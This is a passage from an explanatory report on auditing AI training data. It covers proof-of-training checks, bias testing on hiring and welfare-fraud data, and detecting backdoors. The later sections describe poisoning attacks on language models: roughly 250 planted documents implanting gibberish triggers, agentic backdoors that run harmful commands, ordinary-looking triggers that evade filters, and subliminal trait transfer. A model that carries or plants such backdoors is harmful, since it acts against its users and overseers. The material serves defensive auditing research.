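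Tests on M can't reveal undeclared additions, because the auditor has no copy of the added text. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code to one training segment. Re-running the segment exposed both additions.

The experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion. Checking 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% of the computing used for training, not counting re-runs. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to all the provider's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust. It also proposes that individual chips occasionally save a signed snapshot of the model's weights, which the auditor could compare with the transcript. It estimates that this is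 one to five years away.

### How many segments to re-run

If 1% of the segments are false and the auditor re-runs 100 at random, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To reach 95%, the auditor needs about 300 segments. In a run with 10,000 segments, this takes 3% of the original computing power. The GPT-2 run had only 18 segments, so a provider would have to save checkpoints much more often for such sampling to work.

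Random re-runs are a poor defence against a backdoor. If a provider hides 250 planted documents in one of the 10,000 segments, an auditor who re-runs 300 segments has only a 3% chance of including that one, and would have to re-run 9,500 for a 95% chance. Even an auditor who re-runs the right segment might not notice the planted documents. If each has 1,000 tokens, together they make up about 0.05% of a segment as long as those in the GPT-2 run, a hundredth of the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

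If an outsider planted the documents without the provider's knowledge, the declared dataset includes them. The transcript is then accurate, so every test should pass.

Later methods are meant to make false records harder to produce. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that earlier schemes based on re-running training were vulnerable to forged logs that took fewer resources to make than honest training. In its scheme, the trainer must commit to all the checkpoints from each pass through the data before learning which segments the checker will pick.

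*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step. It takes fingerprints of the data and the model before and after each step, links them in a signed chain and replays randomly chosen steps. Since the model's state after one step must match its state before the next, a provider can't easily add undeclared training between steps. An auditor can then ask whether a particular example was used. With this system, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

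This is a clear improvement on checking a few widely spaced segments, but the chance of catching a cheat still depends on how many steps are false and how often the system replays them. The program that signs the records also runs on the provider's computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the provider can't copy or alter it, which is a strong assumption when the provider is a large AI company with a powerful motive to cheat.

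### Zero-knowledge audits

Proof of training data requires the auditor to see everything. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* shows how a provider can prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset while keeping both secret. The provider publishes commitments to the dataset and the finished weights, along with a zero-knowledge proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. It can then answer an auditor's questions about the committed data, such as how many examples come from each group, and attach a further proof to each answer.

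| Audit in the 2024 paper | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate how highly a film recommender ranks an item, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Check 1,020 flower photographs for copyright matches or count demographic groups | $108 |
| Prove the training of an image classifier whose accuracy is within 1% of normal | $282 |
| Train the film recommender twice and compare the results | $8,456 |

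These prices are low because the models are small. The largest were versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters. Proving one training step on a single image took 47 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

The method has since been extended to much larger models, but only for light fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one such step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on one high-end GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days, which would be practical for an important fine-tuning run. Pretraining changes every parameter over many more steps, so proving it remains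 impractical for large models.

The faster method of Liang and colleagues tests only the finished model. It can confirm a claimed fairness gap because the provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test cases, but it provides no evidence about which data the model was trained on.

### Genuine data can still be unlawful or incomplete

Suppose the provider of the hiring classifier proves that it trained on the 20,000 rows it committed to. The table still contains only 50 people over sixty, and its labels reflect the managers' prejudices. The proof would also remain valid if some rows were poisoned, as *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* acknowledges.

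Whether the data are lawful depends on facts outside the computer, such as what the employer told applicants and what a supplier's licence permits. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose committing to a list of each dataset's sources, processing and licences along with the data. This stops a provider from changing the list later, but if the provider wrongly recorded a dataset as licensed, the commitment preserves that error. The auditor still has to read the licence and perhaps ask the supplier whether it had the right to grant it.

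A proof may also cover only the last stage of training. If the bank in the earlier example proved that it had fine-tuned an open-weight model on its 60,000 loans, the proof would start from the downloaded weights and would not cover the pretraining data.

The auditor must also check that the model customers use is the one in the proof. If an employer runs the hiring classifier on its own server, the auditor can compare that copy's fingerprint with the committed one. If only the provider can run the model, the auditor needs an enclave or a separate proof for each answer it checks. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes nearly 15 minutes, so an auditor could check only a small sample of answers this way.

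## Testing the data for bias

Once auditors are satisfied that the data are genuine, they test for bias mostly by counting the people in each group and comparing rates. Finding out which group each person belongs to is often harder than the arithmetic.

Suppose a logistics company has trained a hiring classifier on 10,000 past applications, 7,000 from men and 3,000 from women. For each one, a manager recorded whether the applicant was suitable for the job, and these decisions are the labels.

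### Who should be in the data

The auditor first defines the affected population, meaning the people the system will judge. For this classifier, that is everyone who will apply through it. Recent applications are usually the best guide to this population, although they may understate the share of a group that the company's advertisements discouraged from applying. Here, 45% of recent applicants are women.

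The auditor should then choose which groups to compare before seeing any results, because even if managers treated all groups identically, about one comparison in 20 would look significant at the usual 5% level. Most of the groups will be those protected by discrimination law. The auditor should also include combinations such as older women, because managers can treat women and older people fairly on average and still be unfair to older women.

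Each row must also record the applicant's group. Job applications usually show gender and age but rarely ethnicity or health, so the auditor has to estimate those or get them from another source.

The dataset has 3,000 women, or 30% of the total, while a representative dataset would have 4,500. In a dataset of this size, chance would shift the share by only about one percentage point, so the auditor should ask the company what caused the shortfall. The applications may date from a time when fewer women applied, or someone may have deleted rows. The shortfall doesn't prove that the classifier will treat women worse, since 3,000 examples may be enough to learn from.

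### Whether the labels are fair

Managers labelled 2,800 of the men (40%) and 750 of the women (25%) suitable. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.625. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. To reach 0.8, managers would have had to label 960 women suitable. Chance can't explain the 15-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 2 points.

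This still doesn't prove that the labels are unfair. Suppose the company was hiring for two kinds of job:

| Job | Men who applied | Men labelled suitable | Women who applied | Women labelled suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 5,600 | 2,520 (45%) | 600 | 270 (45%) |
| Office | 1,400 | 280 (20%) | 2,400 | 480 (20%) |
| Both | 7,000 | 2,800 (40%) | 3,000 | 750 (25%) |

Within each job, managers accepted men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arose because most women applied for office jobs, which were harder to get.

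The table also doesn't prove that the labels are fair. The women may have been better qualified than the men who applied for the same job, in which case equal rates would be evidence of prejudice. An auditor could compare people with similar qualifications, but must choose carefully which columns to hold constant. If one is a manager's rating of the applicant's "attitude", holding it constant may hide the prejudice the auditor is looking for.

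Blind re-rating tests the labels more directly. The auditor draws 400 men's and 400 women's applications at random and removes names, pronouns and other signs of gender. Trained raters then judge them against the written job requirements without seeing the managers' decisions. The results might look like this:

| Sample | Suitable according to managers | Suitable according to raters | Changed to suitable | Changed to unsuitable |
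|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 men | 160 | 160 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 women | 100 | 140 | 60 | 20 |

The women's rate rises by 10 points and the men's stays the same, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way on the difference. So about 10 points of the 15-point gap would come from how managers judged women, even though the breakdown by job had seemed to explain all of it.

Raters can make mistakes too. They may guess an applicant's gender from a career break or a hobby, and the job requirements may be unfair. Managers may also have met the applicants and learned something that is not in the application. Having two people rate each application at least shows how much the result depends on the rater.

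Small groups are a problem at every stage. Suppose 60 of the women are over fifty-five and managers labelled 15 of them suitable, a rate of 25%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points either way. The auditor knows exactly how managers labelled these 60 women, but 60 decisions say little about how managers generally judge such applicants. A rate anywhere from 14% to 36% would be plausible. Compared with the men's 40%, that gives a ratio between 0.35 and 0.90, so the auditor can't tell whether older women fall below the guideline. Halving the margin would take 240 women. With only 60, the auditor would do better to read all their applications.

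### Stand-ins, gaps and errors

The auditor next removes the gender column and tries to predict gender from the others. In this dataset, guessing "woman" for every office applicant and "man" for every technician is right for 8,000 of the 10,000 people, compared with 7,000 for guessing "man" every time. The job applied for is therefore a partial stand-in for gender. The auditor can also train a small classifier to do the same test with all the columns at once, because several weak stand-ins may identify a group when combined.

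A stand-in for a protected trait is harmful only if the model uses it in a way that disadvantages people, and some have legitimate uses. For example, a company has to know which job someone is applying for, but it has much less reason to use their postcode.

Values can also be missing more often for one group than for another. Suppose the years-of-experience field is blank for 15% of women and 5% of men, perhaps because the form could not record a career break. Women then account for 450 of the 800 incomplete rows, or 56%. If the company's cleaning program deletes these rows, women's share of the data falls from 30% to 28%. If it fills the blanks with zeros, 450 women appear never to have worked. To find wrong values as well as missing ones, the auditor can compare a few hundred rows from each group with the original applications.

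### From the data to the model

The last step is to run applications through the classifier and compare its recommendations with the labels. Auditors can often measure a gap with queries alone, as Goyal and colleagues found, but with the data they can also see whether the model reproduced, reduced or widened the gap.

A model can make a gap between men and women much larger without using gender. Suppose the classifier uses only the job applied for. It learns that technician applicants have a 45% chance of being suitable and office applicants a 20% chance, and it recommends everyone above 30%. It therefore recommends all the technician applicants, who include 80% of the men and 20% of the women, and none of the office applicants. The gap grows from 15 points in the data to 60 in the recommendations.

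The auditor should be careful about measuring the model's accuracy for each group against the managers' labels. A model that reproduced every one of their decisions would score 100% for both men and women, even if those decisions were biased. The re-rated sample is a better benchmark, although 800 applications are too few to support conclusions about small groups.

### The legal knot over sensitive data

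Comparing men and women is legally fairly simple because gender, like age, is not special-category data under the GDPR (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). The GDPR prohibits processing special-category data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

Article 4a of the AI Act allows such an exception. According to the European Union's official text, the provider of a high-risk system may process special-category data as far as this is strictly necessary to find and correct the biases that Article 10 covers. It must meet six conditions:

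- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- The data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
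- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

Organisations that use AI systems, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, can rely on the same exception, but Article 4a does not require them to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could deny a group access to a service.

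The article does not mention outside auditors, and its fourth condition appears to exclude them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the condition as "limits on onward sharing", but the text reads more like a ban. An audit firm could argue that it is the provider's "processor", the GDPR's term for someone who handles data on another's instructions. The GDPR supports this argument by not counting processors as third parties, although Article 4a refers to "other parties". But a firm that takes its instructions from the provider is hardly independent, and an academic or campaign group could not use the argument.

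A market surveillance authority is in a stronger position because Article 74(12) gives it full access to a high-risk system's datasets. A provider might still claim that Article 4a forbids it from handing over a column showing ethnicity. The authority could answer that Article 4a governs the provider's own testing and does not limit a separate duty to disclose. The authority's reading is better, but neither article includes a rule on which prevails.

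The deletion rule may cause more trouble in practice. A provider that tests for ethnic bias in January, retrains its model and deletes the ethnicity column has done what the law requires, but an auditor who arrives in June can't repeat the test. The auditor can still review the paperwork. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a checklist that covers, for example, whether logs record every access to sensitive data and whether an auditor can verify deletions. Passing these checks would show that the provider handled the data lawfully, but not that it calculated the bias correctly. The provider should therefore also keep its test program and the totals for each group, which don't identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

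An auditor who suspects that a provider is misusing the exception can complain to the data protection authority. The EU's data protection bodies, in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), stress that these authorities are the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a. They also objected that the European Commission's proposal required such processing only to be "necessary", and the final law restored the stricter wording.

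### Testing without the sensitive column

The simplest way to avoid sharing individual records is for the provider to run the auditor's program and return only totals. Amsterdam did this for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom examining a welfare-fraud model. The city returned counts of right and wrong predictions for eight characteristics, including age, citizenship and parenthood. Lighthouse had to trust the numbers, but saw no sign that anyone had altered them. However, the city could not reproduce its split between training and test data, and some results differed slightly from those in its own bias report.

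A neutral body that already holds the sensitive data can also help test for bias. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a points system to decide whom to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score depended on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, calculated how many students with each combination of these characteristics had a non-European migration background. It rounded the numbers to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups of fewer than ten people.

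Totals worked well for DUO because everyone with the same combination of characteristics had the same score, and there were only 160 combinations. A model with dozens of inputs would divide people into far more groups, most of them too small to report. The Dutch government has apologised for indirect discrimination by DUO and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the bias without any data on background. Their program sorts people with similar characteristics into clusters and keeps splitting the cluster in which the algorithm's decisions vary most. It used 80% of the 214,599 students' records to form the clusters and the rest to check whether the differences between clusters were due to chance.

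| Students in cluster | Classified as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The students whom DUO's system flagged most often were also the most likely to have a non-European background. But this was an easy test, because the bias-testing tool grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores. The data on students' backgrounds came from the statistics office. Without it, an auditor would have learned that vocational students living near their parents were flagged more often, but would have had to suspect independently that ethnicity was involved. Holstege and colleagues therefore describe the tool as a starting point for human experts.

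An auditor can also guess people's ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, as LinkedIn does. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make a gap look smaller. If a share a of the people assigned to one group really belong to it, and a share b of those assigned to the other, then

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true gap of 15 points appears as 10.5. This formula assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to how managers treated people. The assumption fails if managers discriminated mainly against applicants with foreign-sounding names, because the method identifies those applicants most reliably. The measured gap may then be too large.

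Finally, the auditor can ask applicants to volunteer their ethnicity. The GDPR allows this with explicit consent, so the auditor doesn't need Article 4a and can hold the answers directly. However, the people who reply may not be representative. If suitable applicants were twice as likely to answer as unsuitable ones, a group with a true suitability rate of 25% would appear to have a rate of 40%, and one with 40% would appear to have 57%. The ratio between them would rise from 0.625 to 0.70. The auditor can check for this by comparing the suitability rate among volunteers with the rate in the full dataset.

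### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model calculated a risk score for each person from 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 per year.

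Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data. The city refused to release the data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file containing the charts turned out to include the underlying rows. The rows had no names or postcodes. Lighthouse kept them under restricted access, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law, and decided to delete them after publication.

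The training data underrepresented young people, a flaw that querying the model could not have established. People under 27 made up 6.93% of welfare recipients, so a representative dataset would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained only 52. Age was also the most important variable in the model, and younger people received higher scores. The city was therefore sending young people for investigation based on very few examples.

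To test the model, Lighthouse compared how often different groups in the training data scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. It then made copies of the dataset that differed in a single characteristic, such as one with only men and one with only women. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. People with poor Dutch, which is a stand-in for ethnicity, were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as those with good Dutch.

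The two methods gave different results for parents. In the real data, parents were overrepresented among those flagged by a factor of almost 1.7. When Lighthouse changed the data so that everyone had one child and left everything else the same, the factor was 1.09. Most of the overrepresentation therefore came from characteristics associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Changing one column shows how the model uses that column, but it misses discrimination through correlated characteristics. It can also create improbable records, such as a parent over sixty with a young child.

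Lighthouse never obtained the labels, which recorded whether investigators had found fraud, so it could not calculate error rates for each group or check whether the labels were fair. They may not have been, because some investigations had followed anonymous tips or targeted a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients.

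Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city's code included a check for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the check.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

Amsterdam tried to avoid such faults with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

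Before testing the model for bias, the city had to choose a measure. In the table, a true positive (TP) is an application the model flagged correctly, a false positive (FP) is one it flagged wrongly, and a true negative (TN) is one it correctly did not flag. The figures, from Lighthouse Reports, are for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
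|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the first three measures, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. By the fourth it was harsher on Dutch ones, because a larger share of those it flagged had done nothing wrong. This is the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS case, and it follows from an identity. If p is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, and TPR is the share of those that the model catches, then

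false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR,

where FDR is the false discovery rate. The table implies that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. When p differs like this, an imperfect model that has the same FDR and TPR for both groups must have different false positive rates. The p in the formula comes from caseworkers' judgments, though, so prejudiced labels could account for some of the conflict.

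Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On recent applications, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining applications, it did the reverse. In the hiring example, the same method would mean counting each woman labelled suitable 1.42 times and each man labelled suitable 0.89 times, with smaller adjustments for the unsuitable applicants, so that both groups had a rate of 35.5%. The auditor wouldn't need to know which labels were wrong, but no individual label would be corrected.

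Reweighting almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. But parents, who had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared worse by comparison, and the city had not tested for that.

In mid-2023, Amsterdam tried the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations and was not noticeably better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

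Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of its training examples had been judged worth investigating, compared with about 7% of applications under the old process. That doesn't explain why it flagged different groups, though chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference between women and men would be 3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of 3.5 points either way.

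Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, according to the city's analysis. An auditor who measures a model's bias should therefore also measure the bias of the process it replaces. The reweighted model had passed its tests on earlier applications, so an auditor should repeat the tests on new applications after the system goes into use.

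### Counting in web-scale text

The pretraining data of a language model have no column for gender and no label for suitability, so an auditor has to count words and documents. The auditor can measure how much text is in each language, how often the text mentions a group, and how much of it a classifier marks as hateful. The audit of LAION's image captions measured the last of these.

Auditors can also count how often words appear near each other. Suppose a dataset contains "he" 600 million times and "she" 300 million times. The word "engineer" appears within ten words of "he" 1.2 million times and of "she" 200,000 times. The raw ratio is six to one, but "he" is twice as common. "Engineer" appears near 0.20% of the uses of "he" and 0.067% of the uses of "she", so the ratio adjusted for frequency is three to one.

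Counting pronouns ignores meaning. "She proved that women make excellent engineers" and "he said she would never be an engineer" both add to the same total. The method also misses people mentioned only by name.

Even an accurate count of what is in the training data is weak evidence of how the model will behave. The developer may have trained on some sources several times and on only part of others. Fine-tuning can later suppress an association in ordinary conversation but leave it in place when the model scores job applications. The model's behavior also depends on the prompt. Nobody can read trillions of tokens to find what the counts missed.

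Language is the main exception. Models tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so an auditor can count the data by language to decide which languages to test. Word associations can also suggest tests. An auditor who finds "engineer" mostly near "he" could send the model identical applications for an engineering job under men's and women's names, and report the difference in its scores as the measure of bias.

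## Searching the data for backdoors

Counting examples can reveal bias, but an auditor looking for a backdoor has to search the whole dataset, usually without knowing what the planted text is.

### How planted examples tie a trigger to a behaviour

In the earlier example, someone marked photographs of dogs with a white square and labelled them "cat". During training, the model can reduce its loss on these photographs by responding to the square, but not by learning what cats look like, because the photographs show dogs. The ordinary photographs, in which unmarked dogs have the label "dog", stop it from calling every dog a cat.

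Clean examples can help to create a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with a small classifier of handwritten digits. When they trained it on 500 poisoned digits, each with a white patch and the wrong label "7", it mistook only 9.8% of other patched digits for a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the share rose to 60.5%.

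They explain this with a simple equation. Suppose the model predicts the planted behaviour as

behaviour = a × task + b × trigger,

where the task and the trigger each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Every poisoned example contains both, so these examples require only that a + b = 1, and training tends to give the weight to the task. A clean example has the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Adding such examples pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1.

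An auditor might test one supplier's suspicious batch by training a model on it alone. That model may behave normally even if the batch would create a backdoor once the developer mixed it with the other suppliers' data.

### How many planted documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure an attack's strength by that share, which made large models seem fairly safe because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

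The researchers pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

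The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned two chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

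However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour, running a harmful command. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and the trigger was a kind of text that users might type anyway, the largest model ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5%. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor. With only 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all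 five runs.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | No backdoor |
| The same | Gibberish | 250 | Backdoor in models of every size |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning | Running a harmful command | 250 | 0% of prompts |
| The same | The same | 2,500 | 0% to 1.4% of prompts |
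| The same | The same | 50,000 | 0.6% to 20.8% of prompts |
| *SilentCall* (2026), fine-tuning | A hidden action by an agent | Fewer than 750 | No backdoor |
| The same | The same | About 1,000 or more | Backdoor in many runs |

Hu and colleagues used one random seed for each of their runs with few documents, so small differences between those runs mean little. The 161 runs in *SilentCall* support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The fewest that ever worked was 750, and smaller numbers failed however little clean data accompanied them. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger too, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

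An auditor should not treat 250 documents as a safety limit. That number was enough for a simple behaviour in a model that had only been pretrained, and a behaviour that has to survive fine-tuning may need many times more. Even 50,000 documents would be only 0.005% of a corpus of a billion.

### Why a random sample misses them

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 planted ones, and the auditor reads 4,000 at random. The probability of drawing at least one planted document is

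1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

To have a 95% chance, the auditor must read a share f of the corpus such that

1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰ = 0.95,

which gives f ≈ 1.2%, or about 12 million documents. At one minute each, this would take one person more than 100 years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the planted document on seeing it.

The same 4,000 documents are plenty for estimating how common a fault is. If 96% of them pass a check, the margin of error is

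1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points either way. A sample of the size that China's quota required therefore suits common faults, not rare planted ones.

A computer can read every document in a corpus of a billion, but identifying the planted ones is harder. Suppose 250 are planted, and a filter catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents. It flags about 10 million documents, of which about one in 40,000 is planted. A developer could delete all 10 million and lose little, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from the flags about whether the corpus is poisoned.

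A filter that misses some planted documents may not protect the developer either. If 100 planted documents are too few to work, the filter has to catch at least 96% of 2,500 planted documents, or 99.8% of 50,000. This is why Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

### Checking where the documents came from

In a provenance check, the auditor examines each document's history instead of its wording. The auditor groups the data by website, supplier, author and date, then looks for groups that have no good reason to be there. They might find a website that changed owner shortly before the developer copied it, or one contractor who wrote every example containing an odd phrase. This can expose poisoned documents whose text seems normal. It works best for fine-tuning data, which may come from only a few suppliers.

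It is less effective for web text, because a reputable page can contain text written by strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often comments on web pages would reach a model's training data. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web archive. They then planted comments in saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through the tools that developers use to prepare data. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and the language and quality filters let through 5.5% of those.

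Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of all pages, nearly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a large public training dataset. An auditor who checked only the ownership of each website would miss all of these comments. The auditor could instead ask the developer to record which parts of a page came from its publisher and which from visitors, or to remove all comments.

### Searching for repeated text and unusual words

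Searching for passages that appear in many documents catches an attacker who pasted the same text everywhere. Graf and colleagues included a standard filter that removes duplicate documents, but it did not change how many planted comments survived, because each comment was on a different page. An auditor should therefore search for repeated passages as well as repeated documents.

A rare-string search looks for words or symbols that hardly ever occur in ordinary text. It can work very well on a dataset with labels. In the logistics company's hiring data, managers labelled 3,550 of 10,000 applicants suitable, or 35.5%. Suppose 40 applications contain the same odd phrase, and all 40 have the label "suitable". If the phrase had nothing to do with the label, the probability of this would be

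0.355⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁸,

so the phrase would stand out even if the auditor had tested millions of others. With only five such applications, the probability is 0.0056. Among 10,000 phrases that each occur five times, about 56 would show the same pattern by chance.

Pretraining text has no labels to compare, and it contains vast numbers of harmless rare strings, such as serial numbers and spelling mistakes. An attacker can also evade a search for rare strings by choosing an ordinary trigger. The most effective poison that Hu and colleagues tested was varied prose on thousands of technical topics, with a trigger that also appears in harmless text, so a search for duplicates or rare strings would have found little.

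Word-frequency comparison is a broader version of the same idea. The auditor divides each word's frequency in the suspect dataset by its frequency in a trusted one, and flags examples containing words with a very high ratio. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this method on known attacks. It caught every example in a dataset where the made-up word "BadMagick" was the trigger, and every example in a set of facts about Hitler that makes a model adopt his persona, but none in a poisoned set about Israeli dishes, even though the researchers had tuned it to that attack. The method also needs a trusted dataset of the same kind, because almost every word will look suspicious if the auditor compares computer code with news articles.

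### Searching a model's internal representations

A model turns each example into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and examples that it treats alike get similar lists. In the photograph example, most pictures labelled "cat" would have similar representations. The marked dogs might form a small group of their own, because the model classifies them as "cat" by responding to the square. Activation clustering sorts the examples with each label into groups so that the auditor can inspect any small, separate group.

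Spectral signatures are a related method that gives each example a score. If rᵢ is an example's representation, μ is the average representation, and v is the direction in which the representations differ most, then

scoreᵢ = ((rᵢ − μ) · v)².

Poisoned examples get high scores if the poison causes the largest differences among the examples. That is plausible when a few hundred marked images of dogs are mixed with several thousand images of cats. In a billion web pages, the largest differences are likely to be between languages or subjects, and 250 poisoned documents would barely affect v. The method is unlikely to work unless the auditor first divides the data by label, supplier or subject.

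Both methods can find a trigger that nobody thought to search for. They can also flag harmless minorities, such as photographs of one unusual breed of cat, so someone still has to check the results. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets of captioned images, looks for patterns that many examples share and automatically determines how many examples to remove. It weakened a range of attacks in tests of 19 configurations and kept substantially more clean data than some rival filters. But it raised false alarms on datasets with no poison, which would be a serious weakness for an auditor who doesn't know whether a dataset has been poisoned.

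### Using a language model as the reviewer

A language model can read far more documents than a person and can judge what they mean. Draganov and colleagues used one as a reviewer, and it caught every poisoned example in the "BadMagick", Hitler and Israeli-dishes datasets, including the one that a word-frequency analysis missed. They had described the attack to it in advance for the Hitler and Israeli-dishes datasets.

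Reviewers do much worse when each poisoned example is a good answer to an ordinary question. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 such examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested a language-model reviewer and several anomaly detectors. Most configurations found none of the 100. The best, an anomaly detector, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.378, about the score it would get by flagging 100 examples of which 38 were poisoned.

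A reviewer that sees one example at a time also can't detect a pattern spread across thousands. It can reject a document that tells readers to do something dangerous, but an unusual word choice that means nothing in one answer may matter when 10,000 answers share it.

### Subliminal learning

Some data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader could connect with the change. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a language model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. When they trained another model on these numbers, it came to prefer owls too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version *Nature* published in 2026, also reports the effect for broadly harmful behaviour.

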